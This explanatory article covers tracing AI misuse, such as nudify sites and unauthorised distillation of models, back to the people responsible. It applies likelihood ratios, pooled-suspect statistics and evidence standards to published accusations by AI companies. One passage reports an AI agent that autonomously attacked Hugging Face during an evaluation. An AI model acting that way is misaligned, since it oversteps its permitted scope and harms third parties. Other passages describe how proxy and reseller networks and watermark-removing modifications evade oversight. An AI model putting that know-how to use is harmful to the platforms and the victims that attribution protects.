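# Tracing misused AI outputs and services to the people behind them

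## The steps from an AI output to a responsible person

In the study of AI misuse, attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, that a particular operator is responsible for an output or service. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the misuse, such as a company that runs a website for making fake nude images, a middleman who sells access to someone else's chatbot, or one person typing a request at home. Police, courts, journalists and the abuse teams of AI companies all make these judgements, but the records they can obtain vary a good deal.

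The services are easy to find. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harms, counted 181 websites that turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexualised image or video. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their traffic at more than 40 million unique visitors a month and the cheapest images at about a dollar each. For 80 per cent of the domains, the public registration record hides the owner's identity.

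"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Herbert Lin's essay on hacking, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine behind an attack, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, the traffic that hits a US Defense Department computer comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Lin argues that the answer an investigator should look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. The same holds for AI misuse. Someone who wants a fake image removed needs to find only the website that displays it, while a prosecutor needs proof of who was at the keyboard.

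### Detection, naming the model, and attribution

Detection is the attempt to tell whether AI made or altered a piece of content. It is a separate task from attribution and does little to help with it. Finding that an image is synthetic gives no reason to suspect one user of any image generator over another.

Detection itself is also unreliable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that images and videos can carry, compares detectors under shared test conditions. One detector, SAFE, reached 88.4 per cent accuracy on images from generators absent from its training data, but 58.6 per cent when the kind of image changed. The review recommends using a detector to decide what to examine more closely. A score good enough for that purpose can be far too weak to support a public accusation.

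A further step is to identify the model that made the output. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no question about whether one system, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, made a given picture. Identification is difficult because new generators keep appearing, and a classifier that can only choose among ten known models will pick one of them even when an eleventh made the image. If anyone can download the model, even a correct answer still leaves everyone with a copy as a suspect.

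*SoK*, a survey of watermarks by Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), defines "user attribution" as identifying the individual who used the AI. Watermarks are hidden, machine-readable signals placed in AI output when it is made, and the usual technique for user attribution gives each user a distinct hidden message. An investigator who recovers the message from an image has only a code assigned to an account or to a copy of the model, which is not enough to identify the individual. Jia and colleagues point out that people share accounts and thieves take them over. Also, the person who publishes an image may not be the person who generated it.

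### The chain of links

The chain from an AI output to a responsible party runs first to the model or service that made the output, then to the account used to request it, then to the payer or device behind the account, then to the person who was using the account, and finally to the organisation, if any, that the person was acting for.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. A watermark may tie an image to a service, but tying it to an account requires the service's logs or a mark specific to one user. An account record may contain a payment card or an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Investigators then usually go through an internet provider. In Lin's example, they look up which provider controls the address, then use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, to find out which subscriber had it at the time. The provider may be unable to answer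 because it kept the relevant log only briefly or because many customers shared the address. If it does answer, investigators learn who holds the contract but still have to establish who was typing.

A strong early step cannot make up for a weak later one. Suppose investigators are 99 per cent sure that a certain service made an image and, given that, 99 per cent sure which account requested it. The account leads to a flat with two tenants, and no evidence favours either one. The probability that a particular tenant did it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49 per cent. Being certain about the service would raise this by only about half a percentage point. Because no probability exceeds one, the product cannot be larger than the smallest probability in it.

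Evidence about the weak link does help, such as a message in which one tenant boasts about the picture, or proof that the other was on a flight. Investigators weigh such evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is responsible than if the suspect is not. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attribution should stop at the narrowest level the evidence justifies. For example, an investigator who can prove only which account was used should name only the account.

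### Vendors, resellers, users and model suppliers

Several parties may be involved in producing an abusive output, and each has only partial information about the others. The user gives the instruction that produces the output. The vendor runs and sells an abusive service, such as a "nudify" app. A reseller sells access to somebody else's AI service, often through pooled or stolen accounts. The model supplier is the company whose model generates the output, and it may not know that the others exist.

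The vendor is in the best position to see what happened, because its server receives the photograph, sends out the fake, and holds the login and payment reference. It also has the least reason to keep these records or hand them over. The user may know the vendor only by a brand name and a checkout page.

A model supplier that runs its own model sees the requests and the customer account they come from. If the customer is an app with ten thousand users, all their requests may come through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of guidance for developers, therefore asks app makers to attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block that user without cutting off the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells app makers to hash the username or email address first, converting it into a fixed code that does not display the original. The app maker keeps the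 information that links activity to a user, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells app makers to associate every upload with a user. Lawful intermediaries can work the same way. The cloud company Vercel relays its customers' requests to several model suppliers, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing along an opaque code for each end user without revealing the user's identity.

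Even when everyone behaves well, the supplier has a code and the app maker has the name, so an investigator needs both. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. An abusive vendor or reseller can leave them out, and the supplier then sees one unusually busy customer. If a reseller uses stolen accounts, the supplier's records lead to the original account owner, which is a false match because that person is not responsible.

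*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of tracing AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own across websites and other systems, to the people behind them. A victim sees an agent's harmful actions but not which model company or account lies behind them, while the model company sees the prompts and the account but not what the agent did in the outside world. The paper's example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was the attacker only when the two investigations were connected.

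Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent by placing distinctive content where it will read it, then asking model companies to search their logs for that content within a narrow time window. This works only while the agent is still active. It can't trace a finished image on a message board, so the victim of a faked image has to rely on whatever information the file and the website retain.

### Company-run and downloadable models

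Whether a supplier has any records depends on where the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes a scale of access from closed to open. Towards the closed end, a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an app or an API, a connection that other software can call. Towards the open end, the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download and run them, and the company cannot recall them.

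Every request to a company-run model passes through the company's systems. The company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and log which account made each request. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that there is generally no way to monitor downloadable models centrally. When someone runs one on a private computer, no outside company receives the prompt or the output. Files may remain on the computer's disk, but to find them, police must already know whose computer to search.

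This matters especially for intimate images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. ISD finds that nudify tools typically build on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two image generators that anyone can download.

A downloadable model can still leave records, because many people who use one do not run it themselves. Hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve downloadable models to paying customers, and Chocron and colleagues count them among the companies that can tie a request to an account. A nudify vendor that runs such a model on its own server may have records of each request, but the vendor is itself a suspect, and the company that trained the model does not have those records.

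Developers could in principle build an identifying mark into a model's weights before release, but few seem to report doing so. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text and multimodal model families released in 2025, and for a group of image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model. They caution that developers may use such techniques without reporting them. They also cite evaluations in which ordinary modifications to a downloadable model could make its content watermark undetectable.

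### One image, followed up the chain

Elena, a hypothetical student, learns that an anonymous account has posted a fake nude image of her on a message board. She recognises the face from a photograph she shared with about sixty friends.

The board holds the image file as it was uploaded, and perhaps an email address and an IP address for the account that posted it. These records lead towards the person who posted the picture, who may not be the person who made it. On the message board 4chan, ISD saw users upload photographs of women and ask for fakes, which other users then made. In Elena's case, one person could have supplied the photograph, a second run the tool and a third posted the result.

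To find the maker, an investigator has to start again from the image. Suppose it has a small logo in one corner that matches a nudify site. This suggests that the site made the image, though anyone could have added the logo. The vendor that runs the site may have kept the original upload, the time and the account, and a court with jurisdiction over the vendor could order it to hand them over. The developer of the underlying model can't help, because the vendor downloaded the model and runs it independently.

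Suppose the vendor's records do become available, and they show an upload of Elena's photograph an hour before the post. The account has a disposable email address and no name. But its holder bought credits, so a payment company may know whose card or wallet was used, and the vendor logged an IP address. The internet provider matches that address to a flat where four students live. One of them holds the internet contract and another owns the card.

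At this point, the records don't show who was at the keyboard. The evidence for that is on the students' phones and laptops, or in what they told their friends. Elena has evidence too. If only one of the four students was among the sixty people who could see the photograph, that points to that student independently of the vendor's logs, but it isn't proof, since a friend could have passed the photograph on.

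The student who made the image probably has no organisation behind them, but the vendor does. Finding it takes a separate search into who registered the site, who hosts it and who collects the money. These may be different companies in different countries. ISD describes one high-traffic nudify site with company registrations in both England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law, where one entity collects the customers' money and another provides the service. A successful search would identify someone responsible for running the site, but it would not add to the case against any of the four students.

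If the maker had used a downloaded model on a laptop, the vendor's upload record, the credit purchase and the service's IP log would not exist, and the investigation would depend on the board's records and on Elena's sixty friends.

Investigators use six main kinds of trace, meaning any evidence that links an output, account or website to an operator. These traces apply at different steps between the output and the responsible person.

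| Kind of trace | Links it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Output to account; account to device or payer | Who was using the account |
| Legal demands for records | Account or IP address to a named subscriber or payer | Whether that person gave the instruction |
| Payments | Account to payer; service to the organisation that collects the money | Whether the payer was the user, or the collecting company runs the service |
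| Shared infrastructure and leaked data | Service to other services under common control, sometimes to the organisation or people behind them | Who used the service to make a given output |
| Watermarks and provenance metadata (information attached to a file about where it came from) | Output to model or service; output to account if the mark is specific to one user | Who held the account and who published the output |
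| Writing style | Text or code to other work by the same author, sometimes directly to a person | Whether someone outside the set of candidates wrote it |

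## How strong a match is

How much a match should count depends on how often it would occur if the suspect were innocent, and on how likely the suspect was to be responsible before the match was considered. In Elena's case, the trail led to a flat with four student tenants. Suppose one of the four certainly made the image, and there is no evidence yet to separate them. Each student then has a prior probability (the probability before new evidence) of 25 per cent. Suppose also that the vendor's log describes the maker's browser, screen size and language setting, and one student's laptop fits the description. The maker's laptop would certainly fit, and so would one innocent person's laptop in 20. Dividing the first probability, 1, by the second, 1/20, gives a likelihood ratio of 20.

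The probability after the evidence is the posterior probability. It is easiest to work out in odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false, so that 25 per cent becomes 1 to 3. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

**posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**

Here that gives 20 × 1/3, or odds of 20 to 3, and the posterior probability is 20/23, about 87 per cent.

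Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence* that courts often tell forensic experts to give only the likelihood ratio, because the prior is for the judge or jury to assess. Before any evidence comes in, the prior should be the same for the suspect as for every other potential suspect, which they regard as a formal version of the presumption of innocence.

The student has a 13 per cent chance of being innocent, given the match and the prior. One innocent laptop in 20 would match, but treating that 5 per cent as the chance of innocence ignores the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The chance of innocence rises sharply as the number of possible makers grows. If a hundred people could equally well have made the image, the same match leaves an 83 per cent chance that the student is innocent.

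Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake and call a match worthless because many other people would match too. In a town of 10,000 people, about 500 would match, so a match raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. Other evidence can raise it further.

### Searching a large pool

The four students were suspects before anyone examined a laptop. If an AI company instead searches all its accounts for a match, each innocent user it checks raises the chance of a coincidental one.

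Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, analyse the standard "island problem". A criminal with some characteristic lives on an island with N other people, each of whom has the characteristic with probability p. Someone tests a random islander and finds the characteristic. The probability that this islander is the criminal is 1/(1 + Np), where Np is the expected number of innocent people who match and the 1 counts the criminal. With a million other islanders and a one-in-a-million characteristic, this probability is 50 per cent.

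The criminal is certainly on the island, but a company can't assume the culprit is among its users, since the person who made an image may have used a rival service or a downloaded model. For example, a service might have 1,000,000 users and a 0.5 probability that the culprit is one of them. If the culprit is there, the test matches them 95 per cent of the time. Each innocent user has a one in a million chance of matching.

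On average, a search of the whole service produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true matches and about one false match, so about 32 per cent of matches are correct (0.475/1.475). The odds formula gives the same answer for any one matching user. A prior probability of 0.5 divided by a million and a likelihood ratio of 950,000 give posterior odds of 0.475 to 1. A trace with a likelihood ratio of nearly a million, used alone, is therefore more likely to point to an innocent user than to the culprit.

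If the company has searched everyone and found exactly one match, the figure rises to about 47.5 per cent, because the search has ruled out other matching users.

If each innocent user instead matches with probability one in a billion, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.001, and about 99.8 per cent of matches are correct.

The original one-in-a-million test would have been more than enough for the four students. With prior odds of 1 to 3, a match would have given odds of more than 300,000 to 1. The test would also have been fairly safe if none of the four was guilty, since all four would probably have failed to match. But a method that only ranks the suspects and picks the closest always results in a match, so it would implicate an innocent student if a fifth person made the image.

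Investigators can rarely justify a false-match rate as low as one in a billion. A watermark's designers can often calculate how frequently unmarked content would match by chance, but for most traces somebody has to measure the rate on accounts known to be unrelated. If a company tests 10,000 such accounts and gets no false matches, the usual statistical rule is that the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a search of a million users would produce about 300 false matches, and fewer than one match in 500 would be right.

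According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, a single observation is unlikely to have a likelihood ratio above 1,000 unless a relevant, high-quality data set supports it. In the million-user example, a ratio of 1,000 would give any matching user a probability of about 1 in 2,000 of being the person sought. A match of that strength can help decide whom to look at next, but it can't justify naming anyone.

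Narrowing the pool of suspects can make a match as much more reliable as improving the test can. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the maker is one of the sixty friends who could see Elena's photograph, and investigators check only those sixty. A match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 now has about an 89 per cent probability of being correct. But the reason for narrowing the pool has to be independent of the match. If investigators choose the sixty suspects because these people's records already look similar to the culprit's, they are using the same evidence twice.

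### Traces that depend on one another

Investigators usually have several traces. They can correctly multiply the likelihood ratios if the traces are independent, meaning that an innocent person who matches one trace is no more likely to match another. Traces from online services often aren't independent because the services are bundled together.

Suppose two accounts on a service with a million users both send abusive requests, and the company wants to know whether one operator controls them. Both connect through the same proxy, a relay that hides a customer's internet address, and pay through the same reseller, a firm that buys credit for customers. One account in 1,000 uses the proxy, and one in 1,000 uses the reseller. An analyst multiplies the two rates and concludes that an unrelated account has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing both features.

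But the proxy company sells its service together with the reseller's, so 90 per cent of the accounts behind the proxy also pay through that reseller. If two accounts share the proxy, it is hardly a further coincidence that they share the reseller. The correct calculation multiplies 1/1,000 by 0.9, the frequency of the reseller *among accounts that already use the proxy*, which gives about one in 1,100. Even if two accounts under common control would always share both features, the likelihood ratio is about 1,100 instead of a million. About 900 accounts on the service have both features, and most of their owners may not know one another.

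The Forensic Science Regulator calls this "double-counting" and warns that an investigator or a jury may be unable to spot it without expert help. The best-known example comes from a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor had a mathematician multiply assumed frequencies for a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple and a yellow convertible, which came to one in 12 million. But men with beards often have moustaches too, so the calculation double-counted those traits, and nobody had measured the frequencies. The Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction in 1968.

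Slooten and Meester show that a match also counts for less when the most likely alternative culprits tend to share the characteristic. The relevant false-match rate is therefore the rate among people who might have done it. The IP address in Elena's case may be extremely rare among internet users in general, but the four students all share it, so it can't distinguish between them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its model Claude. According to the report, the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing requests meant for training with requests from unrelated customers. Two accounts in such a network could easily share internet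 addresses and payment methods while serving different customers, so these traces are good evidence about the reseller but weaker evidence about its customers.

In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says that information attached to the requests also matched the public profiles of senior staff. There is no obvious reason why requests from other customers of the same proxy would match those profiles, so this should strengthen the attribution far more than another shared address would.

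### How much evidence is enough

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Legal scholars have used decision theory to model standards of proof since the late 1960s. If acting against an innocent person does harm W, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M, acting is the better choice when the probability of responsibility is greater than W/(W + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A company that thinks leaving an abuser active is three times as bad as wrongly closing an account could act above 25 per cent, so the 32 per cent match from the million-user search would be enough.

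| Decision | Usual test | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The company's own terms and judgement | No common figure; may reasonably be below 50% if the user can appeal and get the account back |
| Public accusation | No single test; a false accusation may expose the accuser to a defamation claim | No agreed figure; the harm is hard to undo, which argues for a high one |
| Civil judgment | In common-law countries, usually that the claim is more likely true than not | Above 50% |
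| Criminal conviction | In common-law countries, proof beyond reasonable doubt | No official figure; people who suggest one often say 90% or higher |

The table leaves out some variation. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for certain civil claims, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". A public accusation can also take the form of a criminal charge, which requires much less evidence than a conviction. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, notes that governments use indictments and economic sanctions to accuse other states of hacking, and that domestic law requires at least "probable cause or substantial evidence" for these. Readers may mistake an indictment for a finding of guilt, though no court has yet tested the evidence.

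A high probability is not always enough for a court, either. If 100 customers share one reseller's account and 95 of them used it to make fake nudes, a customer picked at random is 95 per cent likely to be guilty. Yet convicting that customer on this basis alone seems wrong, because the evidence is about the group. Philosophers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence and disagree about how to explain it. Investigators can avoid this problem by looking for evidence about the individual, such as files on that customer's own laptop.

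A 99.8 per cent match to an account does not mean there is a 99.8 per cent probability that its owner is guilty. The Forensic Science Regulator treats the source of a trace, the activity that produced it and the offence as separate questions, and only the court can decide the question of the offence.

### What "high confidence" means

Most attributions express their strength in words instead of numbers. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a study of how governments and security firms identify hackers, argue that this suits the subject. They treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than treating a case as either solved or unsolved. Certainty can also vary within a case, because investigators can often establish how an intruder got in with more confidence than who gave the order or why. Rid and Buchanan want accusers to use the language of estimates and say what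 they don't know.

They also doubt that anyone can reduce the process to a calculation, and warn that mathematical formality can make a conclusion seem more precise than it is. This is a fair criticism of a likelihood ratio built on guessed frequencies, but less of a reason to ignore the arithmetic, since an analyst without exact figures can still ask how many people were searched and whether two traces should count as one.

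US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for such estimates. It is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, gives two interchangeable sets of terms for how likely something is:

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote |
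| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely; probable |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain |

On this scale, the 32 per cent match is "unlikely" to be right.

ODNI treats confidence separately from likelihood, so "high confidence" does not appear in the table. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, an analyst could have high confidence that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

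ICD 203 attaches no percentages to confidence levels and does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". A study by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, found that agencies used different criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The study also notes that the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, did not explain its confidence language.

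So "high confidence" is not an error rate. To calculate one, somebody would have to check how many of an agency's or company's past high-confidence attributions were correct. That is hard when the accused deny everything and the truth never comes out. Anthropic says it attributed each of the three campaigns "with high confidence", but gives no figure for how often its judgements at that level are wrong.

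Forensic scientists in England and Wales use another scale, whose wording could be confused with ODNI's. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends "more probable" for likelihood ratios in the tens, "much more probable" for the hundreds and "very much more probable" for the thousands. These words describe how much better one account explains the evidence than another, whereas ODNI's "very likely" describes how probable the conclusion is. If the pool of possible suspects is large enough, a suspect can still be very unlikely to be guilty even when the evidence is "very much more probable" if they are guilty than if they are not. The Regulator also tells experts not to convert the words back into a number.

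### Grades that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't easily assess a stated grade if the evidence stays secret. They can't see how large a pool the accuser searched, where the false-match rate came from, or whether five listed indicators all come from one reseller's package. Eichensehr argues that when a government publicly blames another state for a cyberattack, international law should require it to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a standard and treat public attribution as a political decision.

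Publication can expose sources and methods, and attackers learn from the mistakes they read about. Rid and Buchanan accept this but still favour releasing more than officials usually do, partly because it makes the accuser more credible and lets other experts improve the analysis. For example, when researchers at several companies and institutes examined the code of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, each group worked out different parts of the operation.

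AI companies face the same choice, and it is harder for them because their logs contain the private requests of uninvolved customers. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had against the three companies without publishing the records, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Those recipients may be able to check part of the claim against their own logs, but the public and the accused companies cannot. An accuser could still publish the size of the pool it searched, its measured false-match rate and the traces it counted as independent without releasing any customer's records.

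## Account records held by AI companies

When a company runs its own model, its records are usually the first evidence in a misuse case and often the only evidence behind a public accusation. The records identify an account directly, but the company has to infer which person or organisation is behind it from details such as payment cards, working hours and the contents of prompts. The most detailed public examples come from American AI companies' accusations that Chinese competitors copied their models.

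### What a company can log

A new customer typically supplies an email address, perhaps a phone number, and a payment card if the service costs money. Each visit adds a network address and some device and browser details. Each request adds the prompt, the answer, the time and the request metadata, which is information sent with the prompt. Metadata can include the customer's API key (a secret code that lets software use the account), the name and version of that software, and any label the customer's programmers have added.

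Two accounts that match on one of these records may have the same operator, but there are other reasons why they might match.

| Record | A match that suggests one operator | How unrelated accounts could match too |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | Hundreds of similar email addresses, registered within an hour | A dealer registered the accounts in bulk and sold them to different buyers |
| Network address | Two accounts always connect from the same address | The address belongs to a university, a mobile network or a VPN (a service that hides its users' own addresses) |
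| Device | The same browser, screen size and language settings | An employer bought identical laptops for its staff |
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | A reseller paid, or somebody stole the card |
| Request metadata | The same unusual label on every request | Both customers installed the same free tool and kept its default settings |
| Timing | The accounts start and stop together | A reseller spreads many customers' requests across its accounts |
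| Prompts | Thousands of nearly identical prompts | Both users copied a popular template |

Prompts are often the most revealing record, because people paste in work documents, names and even passwords. But some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, lists abuse of these agreements among the ways that researchers linked to hostile states get around the company's controls.

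### Grouping accounts into a cluster

An account cluster is a set of accounts that an analyst judges to be controlled by the same person or group because their records share features. The analyst usually starts with an account that has done something suspicious, looks for other accounts that share a rare feature with it, and then repeats the search from those.

Sometimes the suspicious pattern is visible only across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. According to Semafor, OpenAI watches for users who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Any AI developer might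 do these things, so they are much better evidence of what the users are doing than of which developer is responsible.

Each round of searching can also add mistakes. Suppose account A shares a card with B, B shares a device with C, and C shares a network address with D. A and D are then linked only through B and C. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73 per cent. For ten links, it is about 35 per cent.

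Analysts can reduce this problem by ignoring features that many unrelated accounts share, or by requiring each new account to share two independent features with the original group. A stricter rule will miss more of the operator's accounts, so it is better suited to a company that is about to name somebody publicly than to one that only wants to stop the abuse. None of the published accusations described below includes the rate at which the company's rule joins unrelated accounts.

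A company can act on a cluster before it knows who is behind it. Anthropic gives the groups it tracks numbers such as GTG-10007, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", and can then ban a group, describe its behaviour and warn other companies.

### Anthropic's evidence against three companies

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and they sometimes authorise others to do it, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The dispute is about distillation without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it attributed roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Those accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges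 with the model.

Anthropic gave different evidence for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

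MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of these exchanges, and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent.

The shared payments and synchronised traffic in DeepSeek's case could also come from a reseller's pooled accounts, so the link to DeepSeek depends on the metadata. Anthropic hasn't published which metadata led to the researchers or how many of the accounts it covered. A few people with a script could produce 150,000 exchanges, so identifying the researchers doesn't settle whether their employer asked them to do it. In Moonshot's case, the involvement of senior staff makes it more likely that the company approved the campaign.

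The roadmap is weaker evidence against MiniMax. AI companies release models so often that a long campaign would probably fit several companies' roadmaps. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, the operator redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that the operator was following Anthropic's releases closely, as any competitor would. As with the other two companies, much of the case depends on metadata that outsiders haven't seen.

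Records that a second company collected independently can help. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't say which cases. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

### The accusations grow

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The totals ranged from just over 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi to more than 151 million for Alibaba. Anthropic again expressed high confidence but said little about how it had identified several of the companies.

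The most telling new evidence is that some of the requests came from the accused companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers. A few employees acting alone would find it hard to replace the answers a company's product gives its users, so if Anthropic has the facts right, this suggests that the company itself was involved as well as individual employees.

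An alternative explanation is that a middleman swapped the models. Many of the people whose conversations ended up at Claude had reached the Chinese models through third-party routing services. Anthropic describes a group that made the reverse swap, selling cheap access to "Claude" while sending customers' requests to a different model. It doesn't explain how it ruled out a swap for Moonshot and DeepSeek. But it describes the rules DeepSeek used to choose which requests to forward, which suggests that Anthropic had seen some of DeepSeek's code or instructions.

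The total for Alibaba shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret these counts. Anthropic's June accusation covers 22 April to 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for that period at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's later figure of 151 million covers May to July. Both figures can be right if Alibaba averaged more than two million exchanges a day for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day. Anthropic may also have attributed more accounts to Alibaba after June. SCSP warns readers to treat the numbers as the companies' allegations, not as independently verified counts.

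### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) since at least late 2024. They also said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

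Some of the agencies' dates for DeepSeek's distillation can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But of those models, xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

The claim about training has a bigger problem. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the advisory also dates R1 to early 2025. At most three of the twelve models were available by then. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February. DeepSeek released updated versions of both V3 and R1 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant those and given too early an end date. They may also have combined evidence from two periods.

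The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't depend on the advisory's dates, so neither mistake clears DeepSeek. But the mistakes suggest that nobody checked the list's dates against a calendar before publication, which is a reason to give little weight to the advisory's other details about models and periods unless something else supports them.

One such detail is the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the charge and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign does little to support the agencies' claim. It says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Claude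 Opus models, and it doesn't mention Fable 5.

The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so OpenAI's account records wouldn't show Moonshot running a copy. Any evidence would have to come from a hosting company, intelligence collection or Moonshot itself.

Intelligence agencies can have good sources they are unable to reveal, but they can also repeat what AI companies have told them. In the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't say which claims come from which source, so a reader can't safely treat the advisory as independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings.

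### OpenAI's accusation and the replies

OpenAI published less evidence than Anthropic when it accused Moonshot on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

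OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity, not all 15,000 accounts, to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson does not give the size of the core cluster.

OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That concern may well be sincere, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the attribution. The method of the attack is also weak evidence that Moonshot was responsible, because Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar one against Claude. However, Anthropic's report makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, because it describes Moonshot running the same kind of campaign in the same month.

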